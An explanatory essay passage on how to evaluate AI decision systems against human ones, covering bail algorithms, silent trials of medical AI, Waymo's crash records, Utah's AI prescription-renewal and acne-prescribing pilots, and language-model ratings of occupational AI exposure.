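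Suppose a lenient judge handles 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 162 fail, meaning they miss court or commit a crime. A stricter judge also handles 1,000 cases but releases only 700, of whom 105 fail. The tester has the algorithm rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and marks the riskiest 200 as detained, which leaves 700, the same number the stricter judge released. Because the lenient judge released those 200, the records show how they behaved, and the tester doesn't have to guess. If 82 of them failed, 80 failures remain among the other 700. The algorithm's failure rate is therefore 80 per 1,000 cases, compared with the stricter judge's 105.

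The comparison is only fair if the two judges receive similar cases. If the stricter judge works on Saturday nights, when the police bring in more people after fights, some of the 105 failures reflect a harder caseload, and the algorithm gets credit for the lenient judge's easier cases. Random assignment of cases rules this out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) states more generally that the assignment of judges to cases must be unrelated to anything about the defendant that the record omits, and that the judges must differ in how they decide.

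Even with random assignment, contraction doesn't quite score the algorithm alone. It keeps the lenient judge's 100 detentions, some of which may reflect information the algorithm never had. An algorithm acting alone might have released some of those people and detained others instead. Contraction also can't test any policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did. This is a drawback because jailing fewer people is one of the main reasons for wanting such an algorithm.

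### A large gain in simulation

Several of the same researchers applied machine learning to bail on a larger scale. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) relied on cases that reached judges more or less at random, and simulated what would happen if an algorithm's predictions decided whom to jail. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

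These figures describe two ways of using the same improvement, so a court couldn't have both. If judges jail 300 of 1,000 defendants and those they release commit 100 crimes, using the algorithm could at best cut crimes to about 75 with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed to about 174 with the same number of crimes.

The most serious objection is that judges may have information that the data omit. To jail so many fewer people, the policy has to release defendants whom judges detained. Some of the people a strict judge detains resemble people a lenient judge released, so the lenient judge's records provide some evidence about them, but there are no such records for people whom every judge detains. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard corrections assume every kind of person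 has some chance of appearing in the data, which is rarely reasonable when experts agree about the clear cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can likewise report only a range for an algorithm's performance when judges know things that the data omit. A single figure requires further assumptions about how judges chose whom to release.

Another objection is that crime is too narrow an outcome. A judge may care more about violence than theft, or may want to avoid widening racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this and found that the policy reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time. That answers much of the objection, but judges may also have other reasons for their decisions. A judge may correctly see that a defendant is somewhat risky and still release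 her because she is the only person looking after a small child. The study is strong evidence that an algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than judges do, but weaker evidence that it would make better bail decisions.

### The Dane County experiment

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less favourable result from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The experiment evaluated the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that American courts use. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to get out, or release on a signature alone. This tool is much simpler than Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm.

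The judge saw the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, and defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen it. The researchers used interim data on 1,891 cases to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone. Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% of cases to 75%, but didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate.

That change in accuracy can't be measured directly, because nobody can count the defendants who got cash bail but would have behaved well without it. Random assignment makes the count unnecessary, since the share of defendants who would behave well if released, though unknown, should be the same with and without the score. So if the share who are released and behave well rises by two points, the share who face bail unnecessarily must have fallen by two points.

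D'Amour shows that the comparison can use the same two quantities as contraction, the failure rate and the release rate, each as a share of all cases:

change in loss = (1 + ℓ) × change in failure rate − ℓ × change in release rate

Here ℓ is the weight given to one unnecessary bail decision relative to one failure by a released defendant. Suppose the score leads the judge to release two more people in every hundred, and one of them fails. If the two kinds of error are equally bad (ℓ = 1), the change in loss is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, because the extra failure offsets the unnecessary bail that the other person avoided.

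The score never made decisions alone in the experiment, so the researchers could only put bounds on its performance. These are the 943 cases that the judge decided without seeing it:

| | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Where the judge and the score agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the 195 and the 89 affect which made more errors. The judge released the 195, so the court knows what they did. Suppose 20 of them committed a violent crime. The score was then right about those 20 and wrong about the other 175, so it made 155 more errors than the judge on this group. Nobody knows how the 89 would have behaved without cash bail, but even if the score was right about all of them, it would still have made 66 more errors overall.

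Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the bounds further by combining both halves of the experiment. For all three outcomes, following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. For violent crime, the score's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

Whether the judge or the score is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the data favour the judge unless one missed violent crime is more than about three times as bad as one unnecessary bail decision. Many people would put the ratio far higher than three, and at those ratios the data don't show which is better. The score wasn't clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

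### Why the bail studies point in different directions

Much of the difference between the two bail studies probably comes from the cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues asked how much an algorithm could reduce crime while jailing as many people as judges did. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge alone imposed it in 25%. The records show new violent crime in only about 5% of cases. If roughly 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime, a rule that puts 36% on cash bail does so unnecessarily for at least 31% of defendants, even if it ranks everyone perfectly. A less cautious cut-off might have been enough to lower the error rate. The experiment is therefore good evidence against following the county's recommendations automatically, but it shows little about how well an algorithm can rank defendants.

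The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open-weight language model, on the information that goes into the score. It too recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The model is now more than two years old, and the researchers gave it only one prompt, which listed the defendant's characteristics and asked for a yes-or-no decision. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file and better instructions.

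The experiment may also have understated the score's effect on decisions, because what a judge learns from the score in one case can carry over to the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that randomising cases, but not judges, can cause this underestimate. A second randomised trial of the score, in Utah, supplies the data for *Triage Score* (2026) and should provide more evidence. Dyevre (2026) concludes in the review *Man and machine* that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

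### Silent trials in medicine

Old records are often tidier than live ones, and a system tested on them can benefit from details that someone added after the decision. A silent trial avoids both problems by running the system on live cases and recording its decisions without acting on them. For prescription renewals, the hospital would send each request to the system as it arrived, with the laboratory results available then. The system would record "approve", "adjust" or "refer" where no clinician could see it, and clinicians would handle the request as usual. Later, a panel would score the system's decisions and the clinicians'.

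A system can do far worse on live cases than on old ones. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that reads kidney scans of infants to predict whether a blockage is making the kidney swell. On earlier data its AUC was 0.90, meaning it ranked an infant with a blockage above one without a blockage 90% of the time. In the silent trial its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

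The model recovered once the researchers had fixed these problems, so the 0.50 did not show that it was unable to read scans. But the hospital would have been running the version that scored 0.50. The researchers found the fault in the silent trial, before any infant's treatment depended on the model.

Silent trials have received less attention than building models or running formal clinical trials, according to Tikhomirov and colleagues' *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026). *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reports that the review found wide variation in what researchers call a silent trial and how they report it, and no formal guidance on running one. An earlier review, *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), looked at systems that predict which hospital patients will deteriorate. Silent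 evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months, and only two groups reported performance before and after launch using the same metrics. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is now writing guidance. Its leader would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

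The length matters because serious errors are rare. A clinic with 100 renewals a day would collect about 13,000 in 4.4 months. If a panel reviewed all of them and found no serious errors by the system, the upper bound on its serious error rate would be about one in 4,300 by the rule of three. If the panel had time for only 1,000 randomly chosen cases, the bound would be one in 333. Reviewing only the cases where the system and the clinician disagreed would save time but miss every mistake they both made.

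Silent trials don't remove the selective labels problem either. Suppose a system predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and a doctor who can't see the prediction notices the same signs and treats the patient successfully. The warning then looks like a false alarm. And if the system would have approved a renewal that the clinician refused, nobody finds out whether the tablets would have caused harm. Testers can sometimes score the system against an earlier event that treatment affects less. *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring something close to the decision that correlates with the outcome of interest, so the trial's value depends on how strong that correlation is.

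### Replaying crashes in simulation

In driving, researchers can simulate the missing outcome, because the motion of cars is easier to model than a defendant's behaviour. Waymo has long done this for moments when a test driver took over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains the procedure. A simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, feeds the software what the sensors recorded, and calculates where the car would have gone. It then checks whether that path overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user.

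An overlap doesn't always mean there would have been a crash. If the software would have braked harder than the test driver did, the car behind may appear to drive through the Waymo, because that car was recorded reacting to the test driver. Where necessary, Waymo therefore simulates how other road users would have responded to the software, and the result then depends on its model of human behaviour.

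Waymo has also simulated its software's driving in reconstructed fatal crashes from the kind of area where its cars operate, in a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* cited by *PCASim* (2026). Such a replay tests different abilities depending on which vehicle the software drives. Suppose one car ran a red light and hit another. Software driving the first car prevents the crash just by stopping at the light, while software driving the second has to notice the danger and react in time, which is a much better test of how well it can handle other people's mistakes.

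Testing the software on past crashes can show how many it would have prevented, but not how many new ones it would cause. Suppose it would have avoided 90 of 100 fatal crashes. It might also cause crashes on some of the millions of journeys that human drivers completed safely, and those journeys aren't in the sample. If it caused 20 new fatal crashes, the net reduction would be 70.

Waymo also tests the software on a broader range of dangerous situations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) covers more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, and compares the software with a reference model of how a driver would behave. One release, which braked earlier, had more simulated collisions than the previous one. It still met Waymo's acceptance criteria, so the company did no further testing. Outsiders can't easily judge results like this because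 Waymo chose the scenarios, the reference model and the criteria.

The simulated drivers can also be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that drivers in real crashes brake harder as the collision approaches, whereas in crashes generated by two other methods, the other car mostly accelerates into the conflict. A system might fail against these simulated drivers but cope with real ones, or handle the simulated ones well without having learned to anticipate a driver who brakes late.

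### Reactions and cases missing from the records

Past cases and silent trials can't show how people would react to the system's decisions, since those decisions never take effect. The Dane County analysis assumes that a defendant's behaviour depends on whether the judge sets bail, not on who or what recommended it. That assumption was reasonable when defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen the score. If a court announced that software now made the decision, some defendants might take the hearing less seriously, and lawyers would soon learn which facts lowered the score. Patients might learn what to leave out of a renewal request, and drivers might cut in front of a car they knew would always brake.

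The analysis also assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on decisions about others. That assumption could fail if an algorithm released many more people at once, because the staff who remind defendants of their court dates would each have more people to contact.

Acts that take several steps are harder to score against past records. A bail decision is a single choice, so the tester can compare the system's choice directly with the judge's. In a medical consultation, the system may ask a question that the doctor didn't ask, and the record won't contain the patient's answer. The tester then has to invent one, which makes the test partly a constructed task.

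Finally, records cover only the kinds of cases people have already faced and the choices they made. They contain no renewals of a drug that regulators approved last month, and few releases of defendants whom nearly every judge detains. A system's score on past decisions is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle such cases. Simulation can add unfamiliar situations, but only those that someone thinks to include. Waymo said in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that neither simulation nor actual driving alone could show whether its cars were ready.

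## Measured operation under a licence or waiver

Silent trials and replayed crashes leave out the last step, in which a decision takes effect and people react to it. Only real operation includes that step, and for many consequential acts, real operation needs a regulator's consent. Testers can then count what happens to actual patients or on actual streets. But the regulator also chooses which drugs, districts and companies to allow, and a sensible regulator starts with the safest, so the record is good evidence about those cases but much weaker evidence about the rest.

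Utah has tried measured operation in medicine through regulatory waivers, which are temporary, supervised exemptions that let an AI system perform an act the law normally reserves for people. Driverless taxis operate under permits and have a far longer record.

### Doctronic's renewals in Utah

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the state's first prescribing pilot, run with the telehealth company Doctronic, as the first in America in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system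 checks these details against Surescripts, an electronic record of prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

Under the agreement, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after it is made. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Two press accounts differ from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only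 10% of cases in the second phase.

The choice between 250 patients in total and 250 per drug class matters a lot for the riskier drugs. If blood thinners made up 4% of renewals, 250 patients would include about ten who take them. Even with no failures in those ten cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. With no failures in 250 blood thinner cases, it could be at most about 1.2%.

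Utah narrowed the pilot's caseload before the first patient arrived. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes a list of about 190 common maintenance drugs that excludes controlled substances, injectables, short antibiotic courses and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Clinical experts had several more drugs removed before launch. In May 2026 the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding questions about bleeding and regular physician visits for people on blood thinners. It also proposed requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure tablet, so some drugs that need monitoring had stayed on the list. Each such change makes the pilot safer, but the results before and after it describe different caseloads.

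Patients also choose whether to use the service, so those who do may be unusually healthy or have unusually little access to medical care. The office acknowledges that it doesn't know how they differ from other patients.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

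| | Physician supports renewal | Physician wants more information or agrees with escalation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalates (280) | 87 | 193 |

Here a physician who called an escalation overly cautious counts as supporting renewal. The AI and the physicians agreed on about 85% of requests. The AI would have renewed 720 and the physicians 742, but for partly different patients. The 65 prescriptions that the AI would have issued and the first reviewer would have held back matter most for safety.

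Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician reviewed those disagreements, and that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended one. This figure is biased in the AI's favour because the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the second physician had also checked the renewals the first had approved and objected to 5% of them, both would have supported only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

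The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might not have known to ask either. The office has since begun an independent review. Outside reviewers would remove the conflict of interest, but they would need the patient's wider medical record to notice anything the AI failed to ask about.

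The sample was also small. The pilot was still in its first phase, which the agreement set at 250 patients. If the results came from 250 requests, the 95% intervals would be about 86% to 95% for the 91% figure and about 56% to 79% for the 69% figure.

An earlier study by Doctronic itself found that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That study tested a different act from renewing a prescription, because treating a new complaint doesn't involve checking whether a tablet that suited the patient two years ago still does.

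### The licensing board's objection

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill calls for a fresh assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This harm is hard to detect in a five-month pilot because no single renewal looks like an error. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

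The state declined a day after the board's letter. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every refill. This is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it also means that a first phase without harm would be a result for the AI and a physician working together, while the later phases are meant to remove the physician.

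Another complaint, reported in Drug Topics (2026), was that the system can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted in its May memorandum that a full health record would add laboratory trends and hospital notes that a dispensing record lacks, and that this gap matters most for chronic illness, which the pilot covers. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring them to, partly because ordinary renewals often rest on little information too, for instance when a covering clinician works through a queue of requests. It is fair to compare the pilot with ordinary renewals, but nobody in the pilot is measuring how often those go wrong.

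### What a clean start could establish

About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

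If the first phase ends with no harmful error in 250 independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful error is about 1.2%, by the rule of three. A service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year at that rate would harm 1,200 people. If the next 1,000 cases were also without harmful error, the bound would fall to 0.24%, or 240 people a year.

These bounds apply to the AI's own error rate only if reviewers count the recommendations that would have done serious harm if nobody had stopped them.

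Once review becomes occasional, most errors will go unchecked. If reviewers sample 5% of renewals at random and ten dangerous ones go out in a month, the sample has a 40% chance of including at least one. If they sample 10%, the chance is 65%. The agreement requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, so for errors outside the sample, the state would depend on patients and pharmacists to notice harm, and a patient who has a stroke may never connect it with a renewal six weeks earlier.

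The software may also change between phases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because its physicians had found many escalations overcautious. This would move some of the 280 escalated cases into the top row of the table, perhaps including some of the 193 that were rightly escalated. The tuned version would need its own 250 cases. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, raises the related worry that a vendor can change a tool substantially after it has won acceptance, without facing the same scrutiny again. TechTarget summarises this as "scope creep".

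### Acne prescriptions and the 95% threshold

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three more pilots that Utah announced on 5 October 2026. August AI will refill existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor disorders. Nolla Health's app goes further than Doctronic because it can issue a first prescription, for mild to moderate acne, after scoring photographs of the patient's face taken from five angles.

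Nolla's caseload is even narrower than Doctronic's. The app can choose among eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay (2026). Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot accepts only adults and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and review those for the next 400 weekly afterwards. They then check at least 10% a month. This time the company met the licensing board before launch, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. That answers part of the complaint about Doctronic's reviewers.

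To move to the next phase, Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and miss no "hard stops", the conditions that should rule a patient out or send them straight to a physician.

A test on 100 patients can't establish a true agreement rate of 95%. If the AI and the physicians agree on 95 of the 100, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 90% would still have about a 6% chance of passing, and one at 92% would have an 18% chance. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports Nolla's claim that its AI agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. If its true rate were 96%, it would still have about a 21% chance of failing.

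The rule about hard stops is stricter in principle, but its strength as a test depends on how many patients have one. If ten of the hundred do and the app catches them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%. If only five do, it could be 45%. A clinic could learn much more by adding a few hundred constructed cases that include pregnancies and immune disorders. Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but the useful figure would be the number that should have triggered a stop.

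Even high agreement wouldn't show that patients' acne had cleared. Nolla could measure outcomes more easily than Doctronic, since acne changes visibly within months and Nolla's patients check in weekly. But without a comparison group, it couldn't tell how many patients would have improved anyway. Neither HealthDay nor Holland & Knight reported any results a month after the launch.

### Waymo's crash record

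Driverless cars have the outcome data that the Utah pilots lack. The most careful comparison is the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It covers the miles Waymo's taxis drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The researchers worked for Waymo, but they took its crash data from reports that federal rules require the company to file.

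The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes in the same places, limited to the same kinds of vehicle and road. The human rate has to count crashed vehicles, because Waymo's rate counts each Waymo car that crashes. If people drive 100 million miles and have 100 two-car crashes, 200 vehicles have crashed, or two per million miles. Counting crashes instead would give a rate of one per million miles and make Waymo look worse than it is.

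Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The last estimate is much less precise because so few of those crashes occurred. Waymo updates the comparison on its website as its cars drive more miles. In September 2025, at 127 million miles, it reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes.

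Critics dispute several parts of the benchmark, including which roads it covers. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo didn't offer the public motorway rides until November 2025, so a benchmark that included motorways would be unfairly low. One that averages all the streets in a county could be too high or too low, because taxis spend more of their time downtown. Waymo's researchers adjust for where the cars drive, but they can't account for every difference in weather, time of day and traffic.

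Under-reporting of human crashes also complicates the comparison. Waymo has to report minor contacts that two human drivers would settle between themselves, so a comparison of all crashes would be badly skewed against it. For injuries, the researchers assume that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, and so multiply the human rate by about 1.5. Waymo's injury rate is lower even without that correction, which an outsider may distrust. If its rate is a fifth of the corrected benchmark, it is still less than a third of the uncorrected one.

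Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't rely on police records. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the human average over 25.3 million miles. Compared only with recent cars, many of which have automatic braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This second comparison answers much of the objection that the human average includes old cars, but it still includes drunk drivers.

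There is still too little mileage to compare death rates reliably. At the national rate that RAND used, average drivers would be involved in about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, with a one in four chance of none. Fault makes so small a count even harder to interpret. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. A measure of involvement includes that crash, though no driving skill on the Waymo's part would have prevented it.

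The evidence on injuries is strong. It probably carries over to deaths in ordinary collisions, but this is less clear for deaths caused by rare software faults.

### Disengagements and automation levels

Before driverless services had driven many miles, people often compared companies by disengagements, which occur when a test car leaves autonomous mode because the software fails or the test driver takes over for safety. California has required companies that test there to report them every year. Pan and colleagues' reanalysis of those reports showed that a trend is hard to find in them. The count also has more fundamental faults as a measure of skill.

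A company can lower its count of driver takeovers by testing on quiet suburban roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the testing more dangerous. A nervous driver raises the count. A takeover that prevented a death also counts the same as one that prevented an awkward lane change. Once a company removes the driver, nobody is left to take over, so the count can't measure how the system performs alone.

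Automation levels are no better for this purpose. The engineering body SAE defines six, from 0 to 5, according to how person and machine divide the driving. At Level 2 a person must supervise constantly. At Level 4 the system needs no human fallback within conditions set by its developer, who can make them as narrow as it likes. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace can be Level 4, while a car that handles most of a trip across a continent is Level 2 if its driver has to watch the road. The level reflects a design choice about responsibility, much like the user roles Feng and colleagues describe.

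### How far each record reaches

The driving record is much larger than the renewal record. At the national injury rate behind RAND's figures, human drivers would have been involved in roughly 100 reported injuries over 127 million miles, so a large reduction is easy to see. If, hypothetically, clinicians seriously harmed one patient per 10,000 renewals, the expected number of cases in 250 renewals would be 0.025, so an ordinary clinician would almost certainly cause no serious harm, just as a perfect system would.

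Neither record consists of independent trials. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost at once for a second or third prescription. If 250 renewals came from 100 patients, and errors for the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the renewals would provide about as much information as 143 independent ones, and the upper bound on the rate of harm would rise from 1.2% to 2.1%. Waymo's cars run the same software, so they all share any fault in it. In late 2025 the company recalled that software after its cars in Austin repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Its record of few injuries over millions of miles had not ruled out dangerous behaviour in a rare situation.

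The records also differ in who can check them. Outsiders can compare Waymo's crashes with federal filings and police reports, though they rely on the company for its mileage. Doctronic's agreement rates came from its own staff. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for letting an AI system act in a sensitive field: independent checking, a defined scope, monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal and a way to withdraw permission. Under its rule, strength on one condition can't make up for the absence of another. Utah does well on scope, and on withdrawal because the state can end the agreement at any time. It was weaker on responsibility, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice until the state proposed deleting the clause. Nobody has yet validated this proposal, but it would have exposed the lack of independent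 checking in the five-month data.

Konrad and colleagues want each permission limited to a specific use, because an AI's ability can differ sharply between tasks that look alike. They cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one just beyond its ability. Similarly, Waymo's results in Phoenix are weak evidence of how its cars would drive in snow, and an AI's good record with tablets is weak evidence of how it would handle drugs whose dose depends on a recent blood test.

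Waymo can measure its performance in each new city as it expands, because human drivers there soon have enough injury crashes for a comparison. Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once its system has proved safe, but the pilot's record will contain no cases involving injectables, because the company left them off the original list as a precaution.

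## Ratings of what AI could do and records of what it is used for

Few acts can be measured in a real deployment, such as the Utah pilot or a fleet of driverless taxis. For the rest of the economy, economists give each job an exposure score, which rates how much of its work AI could do, and compare it with records of how much people use AI for that work. They attribute the difference to law, availability and choice.

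In the hypothetical health service, AI could do 80% of renewals to standard, but clinicians used it for 5%. Of the 75-point gap, the law accounts for 40 points, the lack of a system for 20, and clinicians' choices for 15. An error in either percentage would change this breakdown. If a rater who is supposed to ignore the law leaves out the renewals it reserves for people, the rating drops to 40%, the gap shrinks to 35 points, and the law seems to make no difference. If the rater overestimates AI and answers 95%, the extra 15 points look like reluctance or bureaucracy. If the records come from a supplier with half the market, they may show use of only 2.5%.

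### Language models as raters

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) needed an exposure score for nearly every American occupation, so they had language models do the rating. They started with the 19,281 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each job, and had one model split them into 99,157 subtasks. Three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every subtask at four stages of AI: older machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents.

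At each stage the models estimated how much of the time AI could save (A), whether AI could finish the subtask alone to a professional standard (B), and whether a person kept an advantage (C), for example because the law requires one. Averaging the answers by time gives each task a percentage for A, B and C, and the score is:

exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings for preparing a tax return with AI agents gave a score of 72. In those ratings, the agents save 55% of the time and complete 80% of the work alone, and humans have an advantage on 20% of the work. Authorising the return for submission, the step with legal consequences, has a weight of only 8% because it takes 8% of the time.

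The models answered A and B twice, once for the technology alone and once allowing for cost, regulation and how ready employers are to use it. At the agent stage, the average score was 55.4 for capability alone and 43.6 with the constraints. The two versions ranked the tasks almost identically, with a correlation above 0.96 at every stage. This may be because the constraints lower most scores by a similar proportion, which would barely change the ranking. Or the models may not distinguish between the two versions, and may simply subtract something from their first answer.

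The wording of the prompts makes the less favorable explanation hard to rule out. A model gave both ratings in one reply and was told to start from the capability rating, work "DOWN" from it and never exceed it. These instructions alone produce a high correlation. Suppose capability ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a rater who knows nothing about regulation gets the second rating by multiplying each one by a random number between 0.58 and 1. The average discount is 21%, as in the study, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings is about 0.96.

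The correlation also does not show that constraints are unimportant for consequential acts. If the law barred AI completely from one task in 50 and every other rating fell by the same 21%, the correlation would again be about 0.96. A total ban on AI prescribing would barely change the correlation across 19,000 tasks, most of them harmless.

Legal limits also affect the capability-only score. The models answered C only once, so its allowance for legal authority is part of both versions of the score. The description of AI agents that they worked from also listed legal restrictions among the technology's limits. Under that description, agents cannot replace tasks requiring a licence or legal authority, such as medical decisions of record. A model that followed it would rate AI as unable to renew a prescription because the law reserves the act for clinicians, although a capability-only rating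 is supposed to exclude legal limits.

The study therefore can't show which explanation is right, though the prompts alone could account for most of the agreement. A better test would put the two questions to separate raters and include pairs of tasks that differ only in the law that applies, such as renewing a prescription for the same tablet in Utah, where a waiver covers it, and in a state without one. Only the constrained rating should differ within each pair. Dominski and colleagues need less evidence than this because they only compare how much exposure grew in different occupations. They judge that the choice of version matters little for that comparison, although they haven't rerun their employment results with the capability-only score.

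Subtracting use from exposure works only if the exposure ratings are accurate in level as well as in ranking, and their level depends heavily on the rater. With constraints included, Claude's ratings at the agent stage averaged 47, Gemini's 43, GPT's 41 and DeepSeek's 27. DeepSeek was a fourth model that the researchers ran for comparison. When Claude rated whole tasks without splitting them up, its average fell to 33. If recorded use were 20%, the gap could be between 7 and 27 points, depending on the rater.

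The scores track use to some extent. Across 141 occupations, the rise in exposure from the first stage to the last had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of workers who told a survey that they use generative AI at work. This is reassuring for a study of jobs, but it doesn't validate a measure of capability well, since a score that matched use perfectly would show no gap between what AI can do and what it is used for. The survey also counts people, while the exposure score counts work. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with one email may count as a user. About 35% of dining room attendants and similar workers say they use AI, though exposure rose less in their occupation than in any other. Subtracting one percentage from the other therefore wouldn't mean much.

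### Feasibility questions for AI researchers

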